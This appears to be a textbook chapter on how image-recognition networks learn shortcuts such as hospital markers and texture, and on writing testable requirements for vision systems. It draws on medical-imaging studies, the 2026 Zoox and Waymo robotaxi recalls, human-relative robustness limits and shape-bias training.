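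Another CNN, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It used the metal tokens that technicians place on the image to mark left and right, but it could also identify the source from other parts of the image. In NIH images, an average of about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Even within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken in the emergency department from those taken on the wards without error. The researchers later discovered that the departments used machines from different manufacturers.

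Zech and colleagues assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, to show that the difference in pneumonia rates caused the problem. They kept the overall rate at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
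| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did in the usual kind of test, but the worse it tended to do on the Indiana X-rays. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia. Mount Sinai patients really were more likely to be labeled with pneumonia, so the hospital is a valid clue, but a doctor already knows which hospital the patient is in.

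DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) examined an extreme version of this problem in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Many early COVID-19 detectors were trained on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the disease. Networks trained this way lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Simpler networks did no better, and neither did networks trained on positive and negative images from the same region of Spain.

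Heat maps, which highlight influential pixels, had suggested that the network relied on the left–right markers and the shoulders in X-rays. DeGrave and colleagues tested this by editing the images. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image raised the odds about 700-fold. As a control, they moved or swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, which had significantly less effect. These results show that the network used both cues, but the figures come from individual images and don't measure the cues' average effect.

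Shortcuts can also remain useful at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which an X-ray was taken, in images from unfamiliar hospitals. If either is related to COVID-19 at both the old and new hospitals, a network can do well at the new one without detecting the disease. Signs of treatment can also act as shortcuts. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) cites evidence that networks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, do worse on images without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat it. Hospitals everywhere use chest drains, so this shortcut can work at a new hospital, but it does not help to diagnose patients who have not yet been treated.

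Some researchers now check the data for shortcuts before anyone trains a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each test for one shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative X-rays better than chance, a diagnostic model could use the same shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. It cannot rule out shortcuts that the researchers did not test for.

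### Inferring race from an X-ray

Researchers sometimes know what a network can infer but not how. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, a task radiologists generally consider impossible from an image. For Black patients, the networks reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from the collection they were trained on, 0.96 to 0.98 on those from other collections, and 0.81 on mammograms.

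The researchers looked for the cue by testing possible explanations one at a time. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, breast density 0.54 and the recorded diseases at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. When they trained a network on data with an equal distribution of diseases, its AUC was only 0.75. Disease may therefore matter more than the separate tests suggest, but balancing a collection usually leaves fewer images to learn from, which could also have lowered the AUC.

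Filtering and masking didn't isolate the cue either. Networks still recognised race after a filter had removed so much broad structure that radiologists could no longer tell the picture was an X-ray. In most cases, one ninth of the image worked almost as well as all of it. The information therefore seems to be spread across the image and across coarse and fine detail. Jabbour and colleagues had earlier reached only 0.66 on a much smaller set of X-rays, and Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the earlier study's training method may explain the difference.

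More recent work confirms that medical models contain demographic information. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* compared one model with three experienced radiologists on 480 chest X-rays and reports that the model encoded sex, age and race beyond human levels. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) tested three general-purpose image models not trained to recognise race. A simple calculation on their features still predicted race with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.78, and sex with an AUC of 0.89 to 1.00. *SHORTKIT-ML* found that the signal persisted among patients with the same diagnosis, so it isn't just a by-product of illness. But the detection methods it compared agreed only moderately, so a result from a single method is weak evidence.

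It is harder to establish whether a model uses information about race when it makes a diagnosis. Gichoya and colleagues suspect that it does, because other researchers had found that X-ray models wrongly classify Black patients as healthy more often than White patients. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) objects that the ability to infer race doesn't prove that a model uses it, and cites evidence that such gaps tend to disappear once researchers account for age, sex and disease. *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* also points out that few studies have directly tested whether models use this information. The objection is sound as far as the cause is concerned, but a hospital still has to measure missed diagnoses in each group, because an undetected illness harms the patient whatever the explanation.

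Results for one kind of image may not apply to another. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasounds, including those from other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate, generalized poorly to other institutions, and seemed to depend on other patient characteristics that differ between racial groups.

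### Telling a valid cue from a shortcut

When a model uses something that people don't, the right response depends on what it has found.

| What the model uses | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A valid cue that people miss | Changes in the heart with age, which clinicians don't routinely use to estimate age from ultrasound | Keep the cue, and protect the image quality it depends on |
| A shortcut that fails elsewhere | The style of a hospital's left–right marker | Break its link with the label in the training data, retrain and test again |
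| A cue whose validity nobody can judge | Fine detail outside the regions that radiologists mark in mammograms | Limit use to tested conditions, keep independent human readings and record what happens to patients |

The same distinctions apply outside medicine. Suppose the road authority's supplier photographed deer in a wildlife park with one make of camera and empty roads with another. The detector may have learned to detect a faint reflection from the deer's eyes, which is a valid cue even if staff overlook it, or it may have learned to distinguish the two makes of camera.

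The obvious first step is to test the detector on data from another site. If it has learned to recognize the camera, its accuracy should fall sharply on a road where a single camera photographs both deer and empty scenes. But a fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the cue was a shortcut, since a lower-resolution camera would also lose a genuine eye reflection. Good results don't prove that the cue is valid either, because a shortcut can also work at the new site, as with the chest drains.

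A more direct test uses images in which the suspected cue does not help predict the label. The authority can compare deer and empty scenes taken by the same camera, as Zech and colleagues did when they calculated the AUC within each hospital. A hospital can test a pneumothorax model on patients without drains. Such tests work even for shortcuts that are common everywhere, but someone has to suspect the cue first.

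Filtering images can help narrow down an unknown cue that a model uses. If removing fine detail lowers the model's accuracy but not people's, the next step is to retrain on filtered images, as Makino and colleagues did. If accuracy recovers, the task didn't require the detail, and the operator can choose a model that works without it. If accuracy stays low, the detail helps predict the label, though it may do so only by identifying the camera or the hospital.

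Masking parts of an image shows where the cue is. If a detector still reports a deer after an editor has replaced the deer with matching background, it is using the surroundings. The editor should also replace an equally large area elsewhere in other copies of the image, because any edit can affect a network's output. Location alone doesn't settle whether a cue is valid, since disease can change tissue outside the region a radiologist would mark.

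To establish that a cue is valid, the operator needs ground truth that doesn't depend on the people whose perception is in question. Zech and colleagues' labels came from radiologists' reports, so if a network had detected pneumonia that the radiologists missed, the detection would have counted as an error. A biopsy can confirm a cancer that nobody saw in the mammogram, and a heat-sensing camera can confirm a deer that staff couldn't see in the photograph. If the model's extra detections are correct at several sites and with different equipment, the operator has good reason to trust the cue, even if nobody can describe it.

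## Writing requirements for what a vision system must recognise

Once an operator knows which cues a model may use, the next step is to write down what the system must recognise and in what conditions. Two safety recalls of driverless taxis in 2026 involved road scenes where a driver should slow down or stay out. In a safety recall, a manufacturer reports a defect to the regulator and repairs every affected product. For a driverless taxi, the repair is often new software.

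### Two recalls and a letter from the regulator

On 20 June 2026, an empty taxi operated by Zoox, a company owned by Amazon, reached a fire scene in Las Vegas. Heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had put out traffic cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed under the guidance of a remote worker, and emergency crews closed two of the three lanes with cones. Zoox found no injuries and no other event of this kind. It recalled the software in 105 vehicles because it "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* describes the incident, and Zoox's own account is in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), filed with the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

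Waymo's recall covered 3,871 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones six times in April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software in June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

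On 8 July, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about what he called a clear pattern of interference with emergency crews. The cars had failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. "Emergency scenes," he wrote, "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" (NHTSA, 2026), using the engineering term for rare situations at the limits of what a system should handle. A developer who accepts this has to include such scenes in the main requirements and test them as thoroughly as ordinary traffic. According to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency has also started work on performance standards that would be objective enough for US vehicle-safety law.

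The recalls are only weak evidence about how machine vision differs from human vision. Both companies' cars combine cameras with other sensors, such as radar and laser scanners, and planning software decides how to act on the result. The filings list things the cars failed to recognise or respond to, such as heavy smoke and ramp closure signs. They don't show whether the cameras, another sensor or the later processing was at fault, or which property of the smoke or signs, such as colour or shape, the software failed to use. Waymo's filing gives two possible faults, one or both of which may apply: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. In an earlier Waymo recall over flooded roads, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the cars could detect water that might be too deep and slow down without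 stopping. Failures of recognition and response can look much the same from outside, because in each case the car drives where it shouldn't, so requirements have to cover the two separately for a test to show which failed.

### Why nobody can check "recognise a pedestrian"

Suppose a contract requires a car to recognise pedestrians. A tester can't tell from this whether the requirement covers a child half hidden by a parked van, how far away the person may be, how quickly the system must respond or how often it may fail. Two testers could therefore reach opposite but defensible verdicts on the same system.

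Engineers can check conventional software against a written specification, but developers use machine learning for vision largely because nobody can write adequate rules for recognising a person. *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) explains that the trained model acts as a specification learned from data. A system can therefore behave wrongly even though its code is correct. For example, inspecting the code will not reveal that the training photographs contained few children.

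*From Failure to Alignment* (2026) shows how much the short requirement omits. In 25 runs of a driving simulator, the researchers kept the weather constant but varied the pedestrian, the clothing, the crossing direction and the place. Detection was unreliable, and it was hard to tell why because several factors had changed at once. The researchers then varied one factor at a time. The system systematically failed to detect children, and changes in the brightness of clothing also led to missed detections. In 50% fog, it consistently missed children and sometimes detected adults late. The experiment can't provide failure rates for a real road, because it was done in a simulator with five fog runs for each type of pedestrian. But it does show that the requirement should have mentioned body size, clothing and visibility.

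A requirement needs both a performance figure and the conditions in which that figure must hold. Engineers sometimes put these in separate documents, but *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) argues for combining them, so that a system is tested against the same figure in each set of conditions. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) gives an example from aviation. During an automatic take-off, whenever something enters the runway, the system must detect it at the next time step with a probability above 0.99.

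Testers can check that statement. If the true probability were only 0.99, the chance of 299 detections in a row would be $0.99^{299}$, or just under 5%. A system that detects 299 independent runway incursions without a miss has therefore met the requirement with 95% confidence. However, if all 299 took place in clear daylight, the result is little evidence of how the system performs in fog, which is why the requirement has to list conditions as well as a probability.

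### Why a test score is not enough

A supplier might offer a score instead of a detailed requirement, such as 95% accuracy on a set of test photographs. If the supplier chose these photographs at random from the same collection as the training photographs, the score predicts how the model will do on more photographs from that collection. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) investigated how much models with similar scores can still differ. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but differ in ways that matter outside that test.

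The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, the number that determines random choices in training such as the starting weights. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first learned from 300 million photographs. These copies differed only in the random choices made in a final round of training on ImageNet. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

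| Test pictures | 50 copies of ResNet-50 | 30 copies of BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet, photographs of objects in varied settings | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

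About 95% of copies should score within two standard deviations of the average. For ResNet-50, that range is 75.7% to 76.1% on ordinary photographs, but about 15% to 25% on pixelated ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs also did little to predict its score on altered ones, as the correlations were weak enough that they could be due to chance. Copies with similar average accuracy still gave different answers. On average, two ResNet-50s disagreed on 16% of ordinary photographs and 51% of the ObjectNet photographs.

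D'Amour and colleagues used the strongest setting of each alteration and tested the models on special image collections, not in live systems. The differences between copies were also small for brightness and for ObjectNet. In practice, the ordinary test score doesn't show which conditions will make the copies perform differently. The same problem appeared in a medical model intended for real use. Ten copies of a network for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test. Only 287 images came from that camera, but the small sample didn't fully explain the larger spread ($p = 0.007$).

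In an underspecified task, several solutions fit the training data equally well, and which one a copy of the network learns depends on chance. The hospital shortcut described earlier is different, because learning it improves any copy's score on the training data. If the road authority's supplier retrains its deer detector on the same photographs and gets the same score, the new copy may still handle motion blur differently. Approving the design is therefore not enough, and the requirement has to apply to every set of weights the supplier delivers.

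D'Amour and colleagues recommend stating the expected behaviour explicitly and then testing it with images designed to reveal a failure. They describe three kinds of test:

- Testers can compare groups within the existing images, such as adults and children.
- They can use images from a changed source, such as a new camera.
- They can compare the model's answer to an image with its answer to an altered copy.

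### A requirement based on what people can see

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turns the comparison with altered copies into a requirement that a program can check. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the system's either. To apply this rule, an engineer needs to know how much an image can change before people's decisions are affected.

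The settings of an image-editing program are a poor measure of change. Adding the same amount of brightness makes a car easier to see in a dark photograph and harder to see in a bright one. The average difference between pixels is no better, because it doesn't match the change that people perceive. Hu and colleagues therefore use Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), a formula that estimates how much of the visual information in an original photograph $x$ remains in its altered copy $x'$. A VIF of 1 means that the quality is unchanged, and a value above 1 means that the alteration improved the picture. They define visual change as

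$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the change is invisible or improves the picture} \\ 1 - \text{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A second formula, used to determine whether a change is visible at all, subtracts the altered image's visual information fidelity (VIF) from 1. A VIF of 0.4 therefore gives a visual change of 0.6. For one photograph of a car, the visual change was 0.507 for a change in brightness and 0.985 for heavy defocus blur.

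The researchers chose alterations using a published checklist of hazards for computer vision, which covers the light source, the air, the object and the camera. Of 50 alterations from two software libraries, 45 matched a hazard on the list, and 31 of those could vary continuously in strength. Several represented the same hazard, so they kept one for each hazard and tested eight.

About 2,000 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short online tasks. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and the participant chose "car" or "not car". Each alteration had 1,000 pairs of original and altered photographs. Five people judged each picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same photograph. In total, the researchers collected 40,000 answers for altered ImageNet photographs and 40,000 for the originals. They also ran a smaller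 experiment with CIFAR-10.

To find the human-tolerated range, the researchers sorted the pairs by visual change and fitted a smooth curve to people's performance. They then used a statistical test to find the point where performance fell significantly below its starting level. One weakness of this method is that a smaller experiment needs a larger drop to reach significance, so having fewer participants would tend to give a wider range and therefore a stricter requirement for the system.

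### Correct answers and unchanged answers

Hu and colleagues define two requirements. Correctness-preservation compares accuracy on altered pictures with accuracy on the originals. If $m$ is accuracy and $t_c$ is the largest visual change that leaves people's accuracy unaffected, the system must satisfy

$$m(\text{altered pictures with } \Delta_v \leq t_c) \;\geq\; m(\text{originals})$$

Prediction-preservation concerns whether the system gives the same answer before and after the change, whether or not that answer is correct. If $s$ is the share of answers that stay the same and $t_p$ is the limit for people's answers, the requirement is

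$$s(\text{pairs with } \Delta_v \leq t_p) \;\geq\; s(\text{pairs with } \Delta_v \leq \epsilon)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a very small change. In the experiment with people, 5% of the pairs were altered by less than $\epsilon$. The second requirement does not depend on correct labels, so an operator can check it on unlabelled pictures from its own cameras.

In a small example from the paper, ResNet-50 correctly classified one of three photographs of cars and two of six copies with altered brightness. Its accuracy was 33% on both sets, so it met the first requirement. It kept its original answer for all three of the least altered copies (100%) but for only five of the six copies overall (83%), so it failed the second requirement.

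These are the limits that Hu and colleagues measured with ImageNet photographs:

| Alteration | Limit for correct answers ($t_c$) | Limit for unchanged answers ($t_p$) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-channel shift (RGB) | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |
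| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |

For frost, a system's accuracy must not fall as long as the visual change is at most 0.84, and its answers must stay as stable as under minimal frost as long as the change is at most 0.91. For brightness, the paper's running text gives slightly lower limits, 0.8 and 0.86, so anyone reusing the numbers should recalculate them from the published data.

People tolerated much more visual change from blur than from colour jitter, which alters several colour properties at once. A visual change of 0.6 therefore impairs people's recognition when it comes from colour jitter but not when it comes from blur, so each type of alteration needs its own limit. When contrast was altered, people's answers began to change at 0.28, although their accuracy stayed steady up to 0.77. This can happen when as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

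Both requirements are relative. A system that answers "not car" to every picture would satisfy both in principle, because neither its accuracy nor its answers ever change. The operator therefore also has to set absolute limits on missed objects and false alarms.

### What a failed check proves

Hu and colleagues tested whether ResNet-50 met the requirements for Gaussian noise, the random speckle that a camera produces in poor light. They drew 200 batches of 50 photographs, with replacement, and added noise up to the human limit of 0.91. The network's accuracy was 99.53% on the originals and 99.08% on the noisy copies, a drop of 0.45 percentage points. The estimated drop had a standard deviation of 0.61 percentage points.

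To be 95% confident that the true drop is no greater than zero, the researchers calculate an upper limit by adding 1.645 standard deviations to the estimate:

$$0.0045 + 1.645 \times 0.0061 = 0.0145$$

The upper limit is above zero, so the test hasn't shown that ResNet-50 meets the requirement. The true drop could be as large as 1.45 percentage points.

That isn't the same as proving a violation. To do that with equal confidence, the lower limit would have to be above zero, and it isn't:

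$$0.0045 - 1.645 \times 0.0061 = -0.0055$$

The data are consistent with a loss of accuracy, no loss, or a small gain. If the estimate stayed at 0.0045, the standard deviation would have to fall below 0.0027 to show a violation. That would take about five times as many independent photographs, assuming the standard deviation shrinks with the square root of their number. A test report should therefore have three possible results: compliance shown, violation shown and undecided. It's reasonable to withhold approval for a safety requirement when the result is undecided, but an engineer who treats that result as a defect may spend months trying to fix a fault that doesn't exist.

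The requirement is also very strict because it allows no drop. A system whose accuracy stays the same would pass only about one time in 20, however many photographs the testers use, because the upper limit for its drop would fall to zero or below only by luck. Writing an allowed margin into the requirement solves this problem. If the requirement allowed a drop of up to 2 percentage points, ResNet-50 would pass, since its upper limit is 1.45. With a margin of 1 point, the result would still be undecided. The margin should depend on how much harm additional errors would cause.

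None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but some of the losses were small. For the four alterations reported for ResNet-50, accuracy fell by an estimated 0.39 to 0.50 percentage points. On several of the tests for unchanged answers, some networks did slightly better than required, though not by enough to reach 95% confidence. The losses on CIFAR-10 were larger, up to 8 points for one network under changes in contrast.

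Networks can also rank differently on the two requirements. Under JPEG compression, one network came second out of seven for preserving accuracy but last for keeping its answers the same. If an operator installs stronger compression, the system could start to fail on different pictures while its overall error rate barely changes.

### How far the measured limits carry over

The limits in the table come from one simple question about cars. People may need more detail to tell a deer from a large dog, or to notice a child beside a car, so the limits don't apply to those tasks.

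The limits don't carry over to another image source either. For frost, people's limit for correct answers was 0.84 on ImageNet and 0.61 on the low-resolution CIFAR-10 photographs. Within ImageNet, the researchers repeated the calculation with two random selections, each containing 60% of the photographs, and obtained curves similar to those for the full set. They conclude that operators can reuse limits for new pictures from the same source. The evidence for this is modest, because each selection was part of the full set. Collecting new data requires little viewing time. The 5,000 judgements for one alteration took 1,000 seconds, not counting the time people needed to answer.

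People given more than 200 milliseconds could probably recognise objects in worse pictures, so the measured range may be too narrow for a system that replaces a driver or a control-room worker.

All the alterations were synthetic, and the researchers chose their strengths evenly across the available settings. Real weather is distributed differently, and heavy snow matters more in some regions than others. VIF also works only for changes such as noise, blur and colour, which alter pixel values but leave everything in its place. It can't measure the effect of turning the camera or of a bush in front of the animal.

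Another limit of Hu and colleagues' rule is that it suits only changes that should not affect the answer, such as noise in a picture of a car. Heavy smoke at a fire scene makes objects harder to see, but it is also a reason to stop. A driving system that gave the same answers with and without smoke would satisfy the rule but could still drive into the scene. The system therefore needs a separate requirement to detect smoke and respond to it.

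The same group later enlarged the experiment. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, tested 7,718 people with 14 alterations and 16 categories, again with views of 200 milliseconds. They compared people with networks that included CLIP and DINOv2, over the whole range of visual change from 0 to 1. One of their measures expresses how close a model comes to people:

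$$\text{HMRI} = 1 - \frac{\text{people's average lead over the model}}{\text{people's average accuracy}}$$

People's lead over the model counts as zero wherever the model does better, so good results on mildly altered pictures can't make up for poor results on badly altered ones. If people average 80% and their average lead is 8 points, the index is 0.90. A separate index records where the model is ahead.

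No network matched people over the whole range, although a few did slightly better than people at particular strengths of alteration. The gap was larger than earlier tests had suggested, partly because the standard collection of altered ImageNet photographs uses only five strengths and leaves parts of the range untested. Shen and colleagues also found that different types of noise affected people in similar ways but had different effects on networks. An operator could therefore measure people's tolerance for one type of noise and reuse the result for the others, but would have to test the model on each type.

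### Whether people are the right standard

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that human performance may seem too hard for a machine to match. They keep it as the standard to make the comparison fair, and suggest that networks might reach it if trained on a wider range of altered pictures. But a regulator or buyer doesn't have to consider whether the standard is fair to a network. If people can drive safely in light fog and a self-driving car can't, the car shouldn't drive in it, however hard the problem is for its developers.

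For other tasks, the human standard is too low. The road authority wants a warning sign because drivers fail to see deer in time. A camera that misses deer whenever drivers miss them would add almost nothing. In its letter, NHTSA also uses a standard other than average eyesight, pointing out that drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail. The law sets out what a driver must do, and showing people a picture for a fifth of a second doesn't measure that.

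The rule can also exclude useful information. If people can do without fine detail in an image, the rule requires the system to do without it too, even when the detail is a valid cue that people miss. A medical device that used such a cue to find additional cancers could fail the requirement if it missed those cancers in blurred images.

The human-tolerated range is most useful as a minimum for tasks that people already do well. The hazard should determine the required level of performance, for instance how far ahead a driver needs a warning to stop in time. If people can't reach that level, the authority needs a better sensor or a lower speed limit, and comparing the camera with people won't help.

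### Requirements for the deer detector

The road authority could replace the vague statements in a typical contract with ones that testers can check. The figures here are only examples.

| Vague requirement | Requirement that testers can check |
|---|---|
| Detects deer | Detects adult deer and fawns, standing, walking or lying down, 20 to 80 metres from the camera, with at least half the body visible |
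| Is accurate | Misses at most 5% of these deer and gives at most two false alarms a night, at the decision threshold used on the road |
| Works in all weather | Meets both limits separately on dry nights, in rain, in snow and in fog |
| Copes with poor images | Misses at most 2 percentage points more deer under blur, noise and compression that people tolerate in the authority's own pictures |
| Warns drivers | Lights the sign within one second of detecting a deer |
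| Handles unusable images | Shows a general warning when smoke, ice or darkness makes detection unreliable |

The weather requirement determines how much testing the authority has to pay for. To show with 95% confidence that the detector misses at most 5% of deer, testers need 59 deer without a miss, or 93 with a single miss. They need that many in each of the four weather conditions. Fifty pictures of the same animal on the same night don't count as 50 deer. If snow is rare, the authority may not yet be able to show compliance in snow, and may have to switch to the general warning whenever it snows.

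Separate requirements for detecting the deer and lighting the sign also make failures easier to investigate. If a deer crosses and the sign stays dark, investigators can tell from the log whether the model missed the deer or detected it and the sign didn't respond. The supplier should rerun every test on each new version, even if only the random seed has changed.

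## Training a model to use different cues

Suppose the deer detector meets its limit on dry nights but misses too many deer in fog, which hides the texture of their coats. The supplier can retrain it on pictures in which texture is a poor guide to the label, so that it learns to use outlines more. Researchers have tried several ways to do this, most of which raise a network's shape bias, but the increase doesn't always explain the benefits. Some methods also make a network worse at tasks that depend on texture.

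### Why ordinary training permits reliance on local patterns

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built the BagNets mentioned earlier to test how well a network can classify images without using the arrangement of their parts. They replaced many of a ResNet-50's 3-by-3 filters with 1-by-1 filters, so that each feature depends on only a small square of the image. The network scores every class for each square and averages the scores over all squares. The average is the same wherever the squares lie, so a picture of five loose wheels can score higher for "bicycle" than a photograph of a bicycle.

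BagNets limited to 9-by-9-pixel squares reached the 70.0% mentioned earlier. With 17-by-17 squares, the correct class was among the five highest scores for 80.5% of photographs, about the same as for AlexNet. The highest-scoring squares show that the networks often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. They identified grooms mainly by the place where the suit meets the neck. Using such patterns lowers the training loss just as recognising a fish would.

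Ordinary networks can combine distant parts of an image, but they don't always do so. When Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs with a program that preserves texture, VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. Parts more than 30 pixels apart also contributed almost independently to VGG-16's score, though deeper networks combined distant parts more.

### Replacing the texture with paint

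Geirhos and colleagues created Stylized-ImageNet to make local patterns useless for predicting the label. They repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. The method, called AdaIN, changes the average $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ of each feature's responses $X$ from those of the photograph to those of the painting:

$$X_{\text{new}} = \sigma_{\text{painting}} \cdot \frac{X - \mu_{\text{photo}}}{\sigma_{\text{photo}}} + \mu_{\text{painting}}$$

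A program then turns the new responses back into a picture. A repainted lemur keeps its outline, but its fur becomes brushstrokes that could appear on any object. The researchers had made their cue-conflict pictures with a different, slower method, so a network couldn't do well on that test merely by getting used to AdaIN.

A BagNet limited to 9-by-9 squares, trained and tested on the repainted pictures, reached only 10.0% accuracy, which confirms that the repainting had removed most of the useful local patterns. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79.0%. The table shows the ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary photographs, counting only its top answer, and its score for finding objects and drawing boxes around them in another collection, Pascal VOC.

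| Training of ResNet-50 | Accuracy on ImageNet | Detection score on Pascal VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 76.13% | 70.7 |
| Repainted photographs only | 60.18% | 70.6 |
| Both together | 74.59% | 74.0 |
| Both together, then ordinary photographs again | 76.72% | 75.1 |

The 81% shape bias mentioned earlier, up from 22% after ordinary training, belongs to the network in the second row, which lost 16 points of accuracy. A supplier can't claim both that shape bias and the 76.72% accuracy in the last row for the same network, because the last network's final round of training made texture useful again. The improvement in detection is more relevant to a roadside camera, which has to find an animal in a large scene.

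The network trained only on repainted pictures also performed better than the ordinary one on almost every distortion that Geirhos and colleagues tried. The exception was blur, possibly because paintings contain so much fine detail. This training would therefore be the wrong choice for a supplier who expects a dirty lens to blur the images.

### Cropping, colour and noise

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested whether texture is easier than shape for CNNs to learn. The test images were large letters made up of small copies of another letter, so both cues were letters and differed only in scale. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. The researchers concluded that the preference for texture comes mainly from the training pictures and how engineers prepare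 them.

One standard training step is random cropping, which selects part of a photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of it, and enlarges it. A crop that small can show an animal's fur but not its outline. When the researchers used the centre of each photograph instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, but its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%. They then combined larger random crops with simple changes to the pictures' appearance. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

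| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
| Distorted colours | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| More pictures altered, three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

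The share of shape answers more than tripled, so the higher shape bias here doesn't just reflect a lost ability to use texture. Distorting colours didn't reduce accuracy and produced most of the improvement on sketches. The change in the last row raised shape bias by another 13.5 points, but accuracy on sketches didn't improve and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.4 points.

Changing the training objective had a smaller effect. Hermann and colleagues compared training on labels with methods that don't need labels, such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated. Some of these methods lowered texture bias and others raised it, but under every objective the networks still classified images by texture more often than by shape.

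### Whether shape bias causes robustness

Networks trained on repainted pictures rely more on shape and cope better with distortion, but either the reliance on shape or the much greater variety of the pictures could explain the improvement. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the two explanations in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* They trained copies of a small CNN, ResNet-18, on 20 ImageNet classes. Some copies learned first from edge maps, which are white outlines on black with no texture, and then from edge maps and photographs together. All the copies classified about 87% of clean photographs correctly. The researchers then tested them on 100 cue-conflict pictures and on photographs with 15 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths.

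| Additional training pictures | Shape answers out of 100 | Texture answers out of 100 | Accuracy on distorted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.69% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.64% |
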